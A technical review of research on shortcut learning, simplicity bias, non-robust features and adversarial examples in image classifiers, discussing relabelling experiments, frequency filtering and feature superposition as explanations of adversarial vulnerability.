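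In these experiments, the core feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, and its noise was correlated with the shortcut's. If the shortcut predicts the label correctly 85% of the time, the best classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut, measured before the features are scaled. This classifier is 90.7% accurate, so the shortcut adds less than one percentage point to the accuracy of the core feature alone.

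The trained networks relied on the shortcut far more than the best classifier would. Hermann and colleagues tested each network on a grid of 900 combinations of the two features and compared its answers with those of the best classifier. Their measure of shortcut bias runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means that the network relies on the shortcut as much as the best classifier does. One network had a bias of 0.53. When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the larger one, and when the shortcut was large enough, they relied on it even though it was less predictive. Deeper networks were more biased toward the shortcut.

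Linear models trained on the same kind of data were nearly unbiased, while a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce the bias. Lim and colleagues' linear classifier did favour the more common clusters, but their data had equal noise in every direction, so a stronger feature was also cleaner. In Hermann and colleagues' data, a linear model can undo the scaling exactly.

Hermann and colleagues also proved a version of the result for very wide two-layer networks. With ReLU activations, such a network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's size and μ is the distance of each class's average from zero before scaling. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to μ = 1.28 and 85% to μ = 1.04, so the less predictive feature has the larger product once it is 24% bigger. The proof uses an approximate kernel and assumes little noise. The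 difference in sensitivity appears only in the ninth derivative, so the theorem gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size.

The researchers then varied the sizes of shapes in images. They trained a ResNet-18 on images of a circle and a square, where each shape's colour was one of the two features. The network relied too much on the larger shape's colour, even when it was less predictive than the smaller shape's.

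An experiment on Waterbirds kept the bird 99% predictive of the label and varied how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, the network's accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much faster than the best classifier's would. Enlarging the bird, removing parts of the background or turning it grey made the network rely more on the bird, although none of these changes affected how often the background matched the label.

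### Colour, variance and noise

In their 2026 study of shortcuts as an evolutionary game, Li and colleagues coloured 90% of the digits from 0 to 4 red and 90% of those from 5 to 9 green, then trained a network to tell the low digits from the high ones. Colour accounted for 25.43% of the variance in the pixel values, while the difference between low and high digits accounted for 16.61%. The network learned colour before it learned the digits.

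Adding random noise to the pixels made the network rely more on colour, although the noise contained no information about either feature. The analysis suggests that this happens because noise hides the features that account for less variance before it hides the dominant ones. Using smaller batches of examples, which makes each training step noisier, made the network rely less on colour.

The evidence on batch size is modest. On new digits with the same 90% link between colour and digit, a network trained on the whole dataset at every step scored 97.10%, and one trained on batches of 128 scored 98.06%. A network that used only colour would score 90%. Even if all the first network's errors were on the 10% of digits with an unusual colour, it classified 71% of those correctly, so both networks had learned a good deal about shape.

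### How the amount of data changes the rule

Networks drop some shortcuts as the training set grows and pick up others. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain both changes by treating learning as data compression. Suppose someone wants to send the labels of N pictures to a person who already has the pictures. The sender can first describe a rule for predicting the labels and then send whatever corrections the rule needs. The expected length of the message in bits is

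L + N · h

where L is the length of the rule's description and h is the average number of bits per label for the corrections. A simple rule has a small L, and an accurate rule has a small h. The theory is that a network trained on N examples uses the rule with the shortest total message.

Two rules have equal totals when the number of examples (N) equals the difference in the bits needed to describe the rules (L) divided by the difference in the bits needed to encode each label (h). In one experiment, colour matched the label 75% of the time and the shape of the digit always did. Each label therefore takes 0.81 bits to encode using colour and none using shape. If the shape rule took 2,000 more bits to describe than the colour rule, a network should switch from colour to shape at about 2,500 examples, so more data helps in this case.

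In another experiment, more data did harm. The researchers made 15% of the labels disagree with the digit, so the digit's shape predicted the label correctly only 85% of the time. Each picture came from one of two equally common environments with opposite colour codes, so colour alone did not help predict the label. A column of pixels at the edge of each picture contained one of 50 patterns specific to its environment. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify the environment, and then use the colour to predict every label.

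Networks trained on a moderate amount of data used the shape of the digit. With more data, they switched to the patterns, which would not help in a new environment. Using more patterns delayed the switch, as the theory predicts.

The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all settings. Real networks switched gradually, using a mixture of features near the switching point, whereas in the theory they switch from one feature to another all at once.

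To estimate L, Marty and colleagues trained networks on each feature separately and added up the extra loss before each network had learned it. The prediction therefore requires these training runs as well as the data, and it uses the difficulty of learning each feature alone to predict which one a network will use when both are present. This is still a substantial result, but it doesn't explain why some features are harder to learn.

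The theory also explains the difference between the joined images and the coloured digits. When both halves of an image predict the label perfectly, h is zero for both, so no amount of data makes up for the complex half's longer description. For the simple feature that was right 95% of the time, h is 0.29 bits per label, so the theory predicts that those networks would use the bands instead if the training set were large enough.

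### Two kinds of network on the same features

Networks with different designs can also respond differently to the same data. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared a plain fully connected network with a small Transformer, the design used in large language models. Each feature was a string of d bits. The label depended on whether a fixed, hidden half of the bits contained an odd or even number of ones, a rule called parity. XOR is parity on two bits, and parity is harder to learn on longer strings. Paren set the predictivity by making the rule wrong in a chosen share of cases.

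The Transformer tolerated wrong labels better, while the fully connected network was better at learning long strings once it had enough data. One dataset showed this clearly. It had five features, ranging from a 4-bit string that was right 60% of the time to a 12-bit string that was always right. With 8,000 examples, a Transformer reached about 78% accuracy, well above any fully connected network and roughly what the middle feature, an 8-bit string that was right 80% of the time, would give alone. With much more data, the fully connected networks did better, though neither design came close to 100%.

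More data sometimes made the Transformer worse. On an 18-bit string without errors, after 10,000 training steps, it scored 75.7% when trained on 8,000 examples but only 50.1% when trained on 80,000. It was also at chance on the training examples in the larger set, so it had failed to learn them in 10,000 steps. With ten times as many steps, it scored 100%. The compression theory describes which rule best compresses a given amount of data, but training may end before the network finds that rule.

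Paren also combined five weak features, each right 60% of the time, with one that was always right. A majority vote of the weak features would be right 68% of the time. With 8,000 examples, both designs fitted nearly all the training data but failed to use the perfect feature properly when it was 10 or more bits long. But when the weak features were only 2 bits long, the networks could still use the perfect feature at 10 and 12 bits. The simplest shortcuts were the least harmful here, perhaps because longer weak features also give the networks more random bits for memorising the training examples.

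These comparisons don't isolate the effect of design. The Transformer had about 35 times as many parameters at the same width setting, and the two networks also differed in learning rate and regularisation. Paren hasn't tested whether the differences carry over to natural data.

### What counts as the simplest feature

Researchers often summarise these experiments by saying that networks use the simplest feature that predicts the label. Whether this is true depends on what "simplest" means. Paren lists several definitions from earlier work, and Marty and colleagues and Li and colleagues supply two more. By these definitions, a feature is simple if:

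- a decision boundary with few straight pieces is enough to use it, as in Shah and colleagues' experiments
- it consists of low frequencies, meaning gradual changes across an image
- a network with few parameters can learn it
- a linear classifier can read it from the outputs of an untrained network
- it depends on only a few directions in the input
- a short computer program can calculate it
- a network can learn it from few examples
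- it accounts for much of the variance in the inputs

Paren expects these measures to agree closely except on specially constructed functions. They disagree in Hermann and colleagues' experiment. Both features need only one straight boundary, and multiplying one of them by 64 hardly changes the length of the program that calculates it. The features are equally simple on those two measures, yet networks relied much more on the larger one. The variance measure matches this result. The example is constructed, but a background that fills most of a photograph differs from a small bird in the same way.

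Program length is a poor measure of how easily a network learns parity. A 16-bit string has 12,870 possible sets of eight bits whose parity could matter, so 14 bits are enough to specify one. A weighted sum of 16 numbers usually takes longer to describe because each weight needs several bits, but a network learns it far more easily.

Defining a simple feature as one that networks learn easily avoids these counterexamples, but it could make the claim true by definition. Marty and colleagues prevent this by measuring each feature separately before testing them together. Their results support the narrower claim that, with little data, a network tends to use whichever feature it could learn fastest in isolation, and that it switches to a more predictive feature when the extra accuracy outweighs the difficulty of learning it.

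### What planted features leave out

A planted feature is usually strong, and the experimenter knows what it is. These experiments show that a network can rely on a shortcut when a better feature is available, but they don't show how often this happens with unaltered data. Natural photographs contain many overlapping features that partly predict the label, and Marty and colleagues acknowledge that a network may then blend several of them instead of switching between them.

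A dataset with one planted shortcut can contain others. Lim and colleagues found that class imbalance was also a shortcut in Waterbirds, where the large majority of the images show landbirds. Their measure of availability, which is based on the patterns a network learns fastest, missed shortcuts that the network learned later. It also rose when they made the shortcut agree more often with the true label, so unlike Hermann and colleagues' design, it didn't separate availability from predictivity.

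Worst-group accuracy can miss shortcuts too, because there may be too many groups to check. With 20 yes-or-no attributes and two classes, there are about 2.1 million possible groups, and nearly all of them would be empty in a dataset the size of Waterbirds.

Weak features are the hardest to detect this way. In the example with 10,000 weak features, the classifier that averages them is 99.87% accurate. Shuffling any one of them would cause about one additional error in 750,000 inputs, so testing the features one at a time would suggest that the classifier used none of them. Shuffling all 10,000 together would reduce its accuracy to 50%.

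## Experiments that separate fragile features from robust ones

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) used trained networks to add or remove many weak features at once. This avoided two problems. Shuffling weak features one at a time can't reveal that a network depends on them, and nobody can list the weak features of a photograph. They concluded that ordinary image collections contain many of the non-robust features that Tsipras and colleagues had described.

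### Useful and robustly useful features

Their definitions are for two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each feature f is scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over the data. It is γ-robustly useful if

E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

where the minimum is over every allowed perturbation δ, and γ is also above zero. A useful, non-robust feature has a positive average on ordinary inputs and a negative one after the worst perturbation.

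In the earlier example with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, the strong feature is right 95% of the time, so its usefulness is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. An attacker who shifts every value by 0.06 lowers this only to 0.84. The average of the weak features, scaled to variance 1, has a usefulness of 0.95, but the same attacker lowers it to −0.95.

Nakkiran (2019) objects in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that the definition of non-robust features is too broad. For any robust feature, there is another function that matches it on every data point but takes different values at points very close by, so every dataset has non-robust features. The objection seems right, but it doesn't affect the experiments, because they test features that networks learn.

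### A training set rebuilt from robust features

Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. The last layer before its class scores outputs a list of numbers, which are the features it uses to classify. They rebuilt each CIFAR-10 training image as follows:

1. Pick another training image at random.
2. Change its pixels by gradient descent until the network's list of features for it nearly matches the list for the original image.
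3. Give the result the original image's label.

Features that the robust network ignores should stay as they were in the random starting image, so they no longer predict the label. As a control, the researchers also rebuilt the images with an ordinary network as the filter. They then trained new networks on each set without any adversarial training, and Ilyas and colleagues report these accuracies on the original test images:

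| Training images | Training method | No attack | Attack of ℓ2 length 0.25 | Attack of ℓ2 length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Rebuilt with the robust network | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Rebuilt with the ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

A perturbation of length 0.25 typically changes each value by about 0.0045, roughly one step in an 8-bit image file. Changing only the training images raised accuracy under perturbations of this size from 4.5% to 48.2%, so ordinary networks are fragile partly because of their training data.

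The rebuilt images give far less protection than adversarial training, however. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested similar networks with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several strong attacks. With an ℓ2 limit, accuracy was between 8% and 21%, depending on the random flips, crops and colour changes used in training. They took this as evidence against robust features, although their best result is close to the 21.9% in the table.

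Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, 2026) found a larger gap under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. A network trained on rebuilt images classified 2.0% of attacked images correctly, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. To find out why, they rebuilt the images again, this time using the network trained on the first rebuilt set as the filter. The new images mostly looked like their random starting images, as they do when the filter is an ordinary network. The network had apparently learned fragile features, even though its training images were rebuilt using a robust network. Crawford and colleagues suggest that robust features contain useful fragile ones, which ordinary training can pick out.

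### Learning about cats from pictures of birds

The second experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is the better known. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and then altered its training images:

1. Choose a target class for each image.
2. Add a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of at most 0.5, typically 0.009 per value, to make the network assign the image to the target class.
3. Replace the image's true label with the target class.

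In one version, the target class was random. In the other, it was always the next class in the list, so pictures of birds were labeled "cat" and pictures of cats were labeled "deer". To a person, nearly all the labels are wrong in the first version, and all of them are wrong in the second.

The researchers trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered images with their true labels. It scored 63.3% after training on the random version and 43.7% after training on the fixed one, compared with 10% for guessing. On nine groups of animals from ImageNet, the scores were 87.9% and 64.4%.

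The result for the fixed version is especially surprising because every training image labelled "cat" shows a bird, and every picture of a cat is labelled "deer". A network that learned what a person sees in these images would call every cat in the test a deer and score 0%. To recognise real cats, the trained network must have learned something from the perturbations towards "cat" that is also present in unaltered pictures of cats.

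The second network could not have learned this from perturbations that only exploited an accident of the first network's training. The result is also hard to explain by boundary tilting, because a direction in which images hardly vary contains little information about their class.

The experiment also supports the earlier explanation that adversarial examples transfer because networks trained on similar data share fragile features. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. As expected, the designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples, although five designs are a small sample.

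Nakkiran points out that the result also implies a way to sabotage training. An attacker could add the same kind of perturbation but leave the correct labels in place. A network trained on these images should then learn to associate each class's fragile features with a different class. Based on the 43.7% result, Nakkiran calculates that the network would give the same share of ordinary test images the wrong label the attacker chose.

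### Is one network teaching another?

The perturbations might also strengthen robust features slightly. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. If the target labels are random, the feature is initially uncorrelated with them, but moving it by 0.1 towards each target class creates a small correlation. A new network could learn the feature from that correlation and then classify real cats and dogs correctly.

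Goh (2019) measured this effect in *Robust Feature Leakage* with a linear classifier that could use only ten robust features. After training on the random version of the relabelled data, it scored 23.5% on real images. Robust features therefore explain some of the 63.3%, perhaps more than a linear classifier can detect. After training on the fixed version, it scored 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so the 43.7% from the fixed version is better evidence for non-robust features.

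In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) made the broader objection that the wrong labels come from a trained network and so contain information about what it learned. Wallace briefly trained a network on CIFAR-10, to 63.1% test accuracy, used it to label the training images, and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these unperturbed, mislabelled images scored 49.7% on the test images.

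In another of Wallace's experiments, a network trained on handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothing, calling a dress an "8", for example. A second network trained only on these labelled pictures then classified 91% of real digits correctly. Wallace argues that the relabelling experiment is a special case of distillation, which means training one network on another's outputs.

In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the MIT group accept much of this description but deny that it undermines their conclusion. A half-trained network might call a horse on grass a frog because it associates green with frogs. A second network trained on such errors learns the same association, which helps it recognize real frogs. The features the first network passes on improve accuracy on new images only if they predict the labels of those images. The experiment also worked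 when the two networks had different designs, so the second network can't have simply copied the first one's weights.

This reply seems right. Wallace showed that learning from wrong labels is less mysterious than it sounds and doesn't require perturbations. But in the fixed version of the relabelled data, the visible features all point to the wrong class, so they can't explain the new network's success.

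Wallace's two-dimensional example doesn't change this. In it, a network memorised random labels for 32 points, and a second network trained on the first one's adversarial examples recovered 23 of those labels, even though no useful feature was involved. But Wallace tested the second network on the same 32 points, while Ilyas and colleagues tested theirs on new images, where memorised labels would not help.

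### Classifying images from fine detail

Filtering experiments avoid Wallace's objection because they don't need a first network. An image is a sum of wave patterns, from low frequencies (gradual changes) to high ones (fine detail). Researchers remove either the low frequencies with a high-pass filter or the high ones with a low-pass filter.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained and tested networks on heavily filtered ImageNet photographs. A high-pass filter left detail that was nearly invisible unless the researchers amplified it, yet a network using that detail classified about 50% of the images correctly among 1,000 classes. With a low-pass filter that left only blobs of colour, accuracy was still above 30%. Unaltered photographs therefore contain predictive features that people can barely see.

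*High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reports that a network trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images sometimes relied on high-frequency detail even when the visible content was available. The paper includes eight images split into low and high frequencies. The network misclassified the low-frequency part, which looked almost the same as the original, but correctly classified the high-frequency part, in which a person could hardly see anything. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

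Wang and colleagues also trained networks on either the low or the high frequencies of each image and tested them on whole images. The low-frequency networks scored between 62% and 77%, depending on the cut-off, but the high-frequency networks scored only 9% to 20%. All of them had fitted at least 94% of their training images.

These low scores don't show that fine detail contains little information about the class. A network trained only on fine detail may fail on whole images because the low frequencies are new to it and much stronger than the detail. Yin and colleagues, who filtered their test images the same way as their training images, found 50% accuracy on a much harder task.

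### Which frequencies matter

These results encouraged the idea that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency noise. JPEG compression discards fine detail, so it might remove such noise, and several groups had proposed it as a defence.

Yin and colleagues measured the frequencies in perturbations that fooled CIFAR-10 networks. Perturbations against an ordinary network were spread evenly over all frequencies, so they contained proportionally more fine detail than photographs do. Perturbations against an adversarially trained network were mostly low-frequency.

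The researchers also added one wave pattern at a time to the test images. Ordinary networks made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies, so an attacker who can't use fine detail can still use many coarser patterns. On ImageNet, some single patterns reduced accuracy to below 10% while leaving the subject recognisable.

Adversarial training made networks much less sensitive to high frequencies but more sensitive to the lowest ones. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy on images with one kind of pixel noise from 68% to 83%, but lowered accuracy on images with simulated fog, which mainly changes the low frequencies, from 90% to 73%. Training a network to resist small perturbations can therefore make it more vulnerable to other changes.

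The frequencies that matter also depend on the images. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, found large differences between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on datasets derived from ImageNet, and concluded that adversarial examples are neither a high-frequency nor a low-frequency phenomenon. Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, made networks use particular frequency ranges. With the same constraint, accuracy under attack differed by up to 41 percentage points between datasets.

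It is still unclear how fragile features relate to frequency. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) describes earlier findings as contradictory and notes that attacks work better when they target both low and high frequencies. Non-robust features therefore can't simply be high-frequency features, and no filter is likely to remove them all.

### Networks that learn without labels

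Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features are useful to networks trained in other ways. They compared ordinary training with three methods that don't use labels:

- contrastive learning, in which the network learns to match altered copies of the same image
- masked image modelling, in which it fills in hidden parts of an image
- diffusion, in which it removes noise from an image

Researchers used each of four methods to train networks on images rebuilt from either robust or non-robust features, then fitted a linear classifier to each network's outputs. They divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio among the four methods was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, the ratio for non-robust features was 0.65 with ordinary training but 0.07 with contrastive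 learning.

Similarly, adversarial examples transferred well between three network designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training method rather than real features.

That conclusion goes too far, because a feature is useful in the original sense if it correlates with the label, whether or not every training method picks it up. The comparison also favoured robust features. Li and colleagues put no limit on the changes when they rebuilt CIFAR-10 images from robust features, but they limited the changes to a length of 0.5 for non-robust features. As a result, the non-robust images still looked like their random starting images, and a network trained to fill in hidden patches would mostly learn about that irrelevant content.

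The results show that two networks trained on the same images by different methods may not share fragile features, which limits how well shared features can explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses whether features this specific to a way of learning belong to the world or are artifacts.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

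Nakkiran showed that an adversarial example doesn't have to contain useful features at all. An ordinary targeted attack lowers the loss for the target class t on one network f. Nakkiran's attack also uses ten other networks f₁ to f₁₀ of the same design, and minimises

L(f, x′, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

where x′ is the altered image and y its true class. The first term makes f choose the wrong class, while the second keeps the other ten networks on the right one. This discourages any change that other networks would also treat as evidence for the target class.

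Nakkiran then repeated the fixed version of the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 with both kinds of attack. The last two columns of this table show how a new network trained on the relabelled images classified ordinary test images. "True class" is the share it classified correctly, and "next class" is the share it gave the next label in the list, which is what a network that learned only the visible features would do.

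| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Also fools a new network | True class | Next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the attacked network almost every time but rarely fooled other networks, and new networks trained on them learned nothing useful. The perturbations therefore exploit faults specific to the attacked network. This result also counts against the simplest version of Wallace's account, because here too every label matches the attacked network's prediction for the altered image, yet the new networks don't learn to classify real images.

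Even with the ordinary ℓ∞ attack, the new network's predictions matched the visible features more often than the fragile ones. Engstrom and colleagues report the opposite for their own networks, so the result seems to depend on the attack and the training.

Nakkiran also constructed a dataset with no fragile features. Its images are all black or all white, with pixel values near −1 or 1 and a little random noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. A ResNet-18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 such images classified almost every test image differently after a perturbation of 0.01. The network was still robust after a single pass through the training data, and became fragile by memorising the wrong labels.

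Engstrom and colleagues agree that such faults exist and say they never meant to deny it. They claim that correcting the faults would not be enough, because networks would still learn fragile features that predict the label.

### How common each kind is

Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment in January 2026 and reproduced both findings. Accuracy was 62.0% with random target classes and 33.4% with fixed ones. With Nakkiran's perturbations, it was 11.3% and 7.8%, close to guessing.

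They also estimated how often an ordinary attack produces each kind of adversarial example. They trained four more networks of the same design from different random starting weights and measured how much a perturbation changed those networks' average output. They then divided this change by the typical difference in output between real images of the two classes. A value near 0 means the perturbation barely affects the other networks, and a value near 1 means it also changes the class they predict.

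For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the share of successful attacks with a value below 0.1 depended strongly on the ℓ∞ limit:

| Limit | Successful attacks with a value below 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

The smallest attacks mostly exploit faults specific to one network, while larger ones almost always change features that other networks also use. Nakkiran's attack worked at the 8/255 limit, so these faults can still be exploited at that size, but an ordinary attack rarely does so.

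The measure assumes that whatever affects several networks is a feature of the data. Networks of the same design could also share faults, for instance if they store features in similarly overlapping directions. But the two kinds of adversarial example also behave differently in other tests. After random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes, ordinary adversarial examples kept their target class 95% of the time, compared with 4% for non-transferring ones, which usually went back to their true class.

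Training methods also affect fragile and robust features differently. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly. It reduced the share of faults at the 1/255 limit from 64.3% to 27.8%, but the perturbation needed to change shared features still averaged 0.38 in length. Adversarial training raised that average to 1.61.

The relabelling experiment establishes that some adversarial perturbations carry information that predicts the labels of unaltered images, but Nakkiran's examples show that others don't. A defence that only corrects the faults of individual networks will leave the predictive but fragile features in place.

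## Measurements of how features interfere inside a network

Crawford and colleagues' measure can't distinguish between a fragile feature that several networks share and a shared weakness in how they store features. Since 2025, several groups have measured how networks store features and tested whether this explains which perturbations succeed and which transfer.

### More features than dimensions

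Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations. Many researchers assume that a layer represents each feature as a direction in the space of these lists. If feature i is present with strength aᵢ and has direction vᵢ, the activations are approximately

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_M v_M

A layer with m dimensions can have at most m mutually perpendicular directions. In superposition, a layer represents more than m features, so some of their directions overlap. For example, ResNet-18 computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from a layer of 512 numbers.

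To read feature j, the next layer takes the dot product of h with vⱼ. If every direction has length 1, the result is

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i other than j

The first term is the feature's own strength. The sum is interference from the other features, each weighted by how much its direction overlaps with vⱼ. Interference is usually small on ordinary inputs because most features are absent, but an attacker can slightly activate many of them in combinations that ordinary inputs never produce.

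Small overlaps between features can add up to a large error. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.04. If a feature shares those dimensions with 999 others, changing each of the others by 0.01 in the most harmful direction shifts that feature's readout by about 0.35. Changes of the same size with random signs would shift it by about 0.014. The same arithmetic applies to weak features in a linear classifier, where the changes are to pixels instead of activations.

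### Five features in a plane

Suppose a network stores the evidence for five classes as unit vectors spaced 72° apart in a plane. An input contains evidence of 1 for class 1, 0.9 for class 2 and none for the others, so the right answer is class 1. The readout is 1 + 0.9 × 0.309 = 1.278 for class 1 and 0.9 + 0.309 = 1.209 for class 2, so class 1 leads by about 0.069.

| Evidence for | Overlap with class 1 | Overlap with class 2 | Change in class 1's lead per unit |
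|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 1 | 0.309 | +0.691 |
| Class 2 | 0.309 | 1 | −0.691 |
| Class 3 | −0.809 | 0.309 | −1.118 |
| Class 4 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0 |
| Class 5 | 0.309 | −0.809 | +1.118 |

Raising the evidence for class 3 from 0 to 0.07 reduces class 1's lead over class 2 by about 0.078, so the network wrongly outputs "class 2" even though class 1 still has the most evidence. Evidence for class 3 is irrelevant to the choice between classes 1 and 2, yet each unit of it reduces the lead more than a unit of evidence for class 2 does.

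The most efficient attack changes four of the features in proportion to the last column, and a change of total length 0.037 erases the lead. With five perpendicular directions, the shortest change that erases the lead would be 0.071 long. That change would also make the evidence for classes 1 and 2 equal, so a tie would be the correct output.

### A task with known answers

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained networks on a larger version of this problem. Each input is a list of numbers divided into k groups, one per class, and the correct class is the group with the largest sum. The network compresses the list to m numbers, where m is smaller than k, and computes the class scores from those. Because the sums define the true class, the researchers could check exactly whether a perturbation had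 changed it, which isn't possible with photographs.

They proved that the most efficient perturbation for raising class k's score relative to class j's is proportional to

Wᵀ(w_k − w_j)

where W is the matrix that compresses the input and each w is the direction that the network uses to read a class. They then compared this prediction with the perturbations that a gradient search found. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

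This agreement is only weak evidence for the formula. In a linear network, the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores, so a search that follows gradients is almost certain to match it. An attack based on random search is a fairer test, and its similarity to the prediction was 0.55 with 90 classes.

Removing the superposition gives stronger evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. Crowding classes into few dimensions matters much more than the number of classes, since accuracy under attack was still 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions.

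### Why an attack on one network works on another

Interference depends only on the angles between directions. If a second network has the same arrangement of features, even if the whole arrangement is rotated, the same perturbation is the most efficient attack on both. A different arrangement can reverse the perturbation's effect. For example, if the second network swaps the directions of classes 3 and 5 in the plane, raising the evidence for class 3 by 0.07 increases class 1's lead from 0.069 to 0.147, and the attack fails.

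Stevinson and colleagues tested this explanation of transfer by changing which features occur together in the training data. When features often occur together, training tends to arrange them so that they interfere little, and stronger correlations leave fewer possible arrangements.

- When features occurred independently, networks with different starting weights arranged them differently, and 5% of attacks transferred.
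- When each class had a partner whose features occurred with its own, 33% transferred.
- When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours often occurred together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

This account doesn't require fragile features in the data, since every number in the task is legitimate evidence for its class. It is compatible with the explanation Ilyas and colleagues drew from their relabelling experiment, because the shared arrangement also comes from the data. But under this account, two networks can share a fault without sharing a fragile feature.

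### Image classifiers with a narrow layer

For a more realistic test, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, image networks with the same basic design as language models. They inserted a layer with 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions just before the scores for the ten CIFAR-10 classes. For each successful attack, they measured how much the perturbation raised or lowered each class score, and compared these changes with those predicted from the overlaps in the last layer. They left out the original and target classes because any successful attack moves those scores in a known direction.

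One perturbation that turned a truck into a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". Across all attacks, the correlation between measured and predicted pushes was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. The correlation also fell in a ResNet-50, from 0.80 to 0.33, while the network's accuracy stayed above 94% at every width.

Much of this pattern follows from the design. With two dimensions, all ten scores are weighted sums of the same two numbers, so they have to change together. With ten dimensions, the network can space the class directions evenly, so an attack that changes the prediction from one class to another need not affect the other eight scores. The correlations therefore show which other scores change during an attack, but not that overlap makes the attack possible.

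Accuracy under attack barely depended on the width of the last layer. Perturbations with an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255 reduced accuracy from 57.6% to 11.5% when the layer had two dimensions, and from 89.1% to 13.8% when it had ten. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that the fragility isn't just a result of low capacity, because accuracy on blurred or noisy images did improve with width. The accuracies under attack also imply that overlap in the last layer was not the main reason these networks were fragile. Features might still overlap in earlier layers, whose width the researchers didn't vary.

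A wide layer can still be crowded if the network uses only a few of its dimensions. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions a transformer effectively used from 29 to 6, while the correlation between measured and predicted pushes rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Networks with different starting weights usually learned similar overlaps, with "cat" close to "dog", for example. But networks pretrained on millions of other images classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, and their class directions were evenly spaced in an order that varied at random. Shared geometry in the last layer is therefore unlikely to explain transfer between very accurate networks.

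Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. They expect attacks to exploit whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation, which may be superposition in networks with little spare capacity and another weakness in other networks. The synthetic task supports the claim that superposition is sufficient. It is still unknown how much superposition contributes to vulnerability in ordinary image classifiers.

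### Changing superposition and changing robustness

The idea that superposition makes networks fragile dates from at least 2022, when Elhage and colleagues ran adversarial attacks on small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, August 2025) repeated that test with stronger attacks and added two tests of whether robustness also affects superposition.

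Their small networks compress 100 features into 20 numbers and reconstruct the features from them. When features are rarely present, they seldom interfere, so the network can store more of them. The researchers controlled superposition in 30 networks by varying how often features were present, and found that networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack. Vulnerability dipped when the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Each feature then overlaps with only one other, so an attacker probably has few overlaps to combine.

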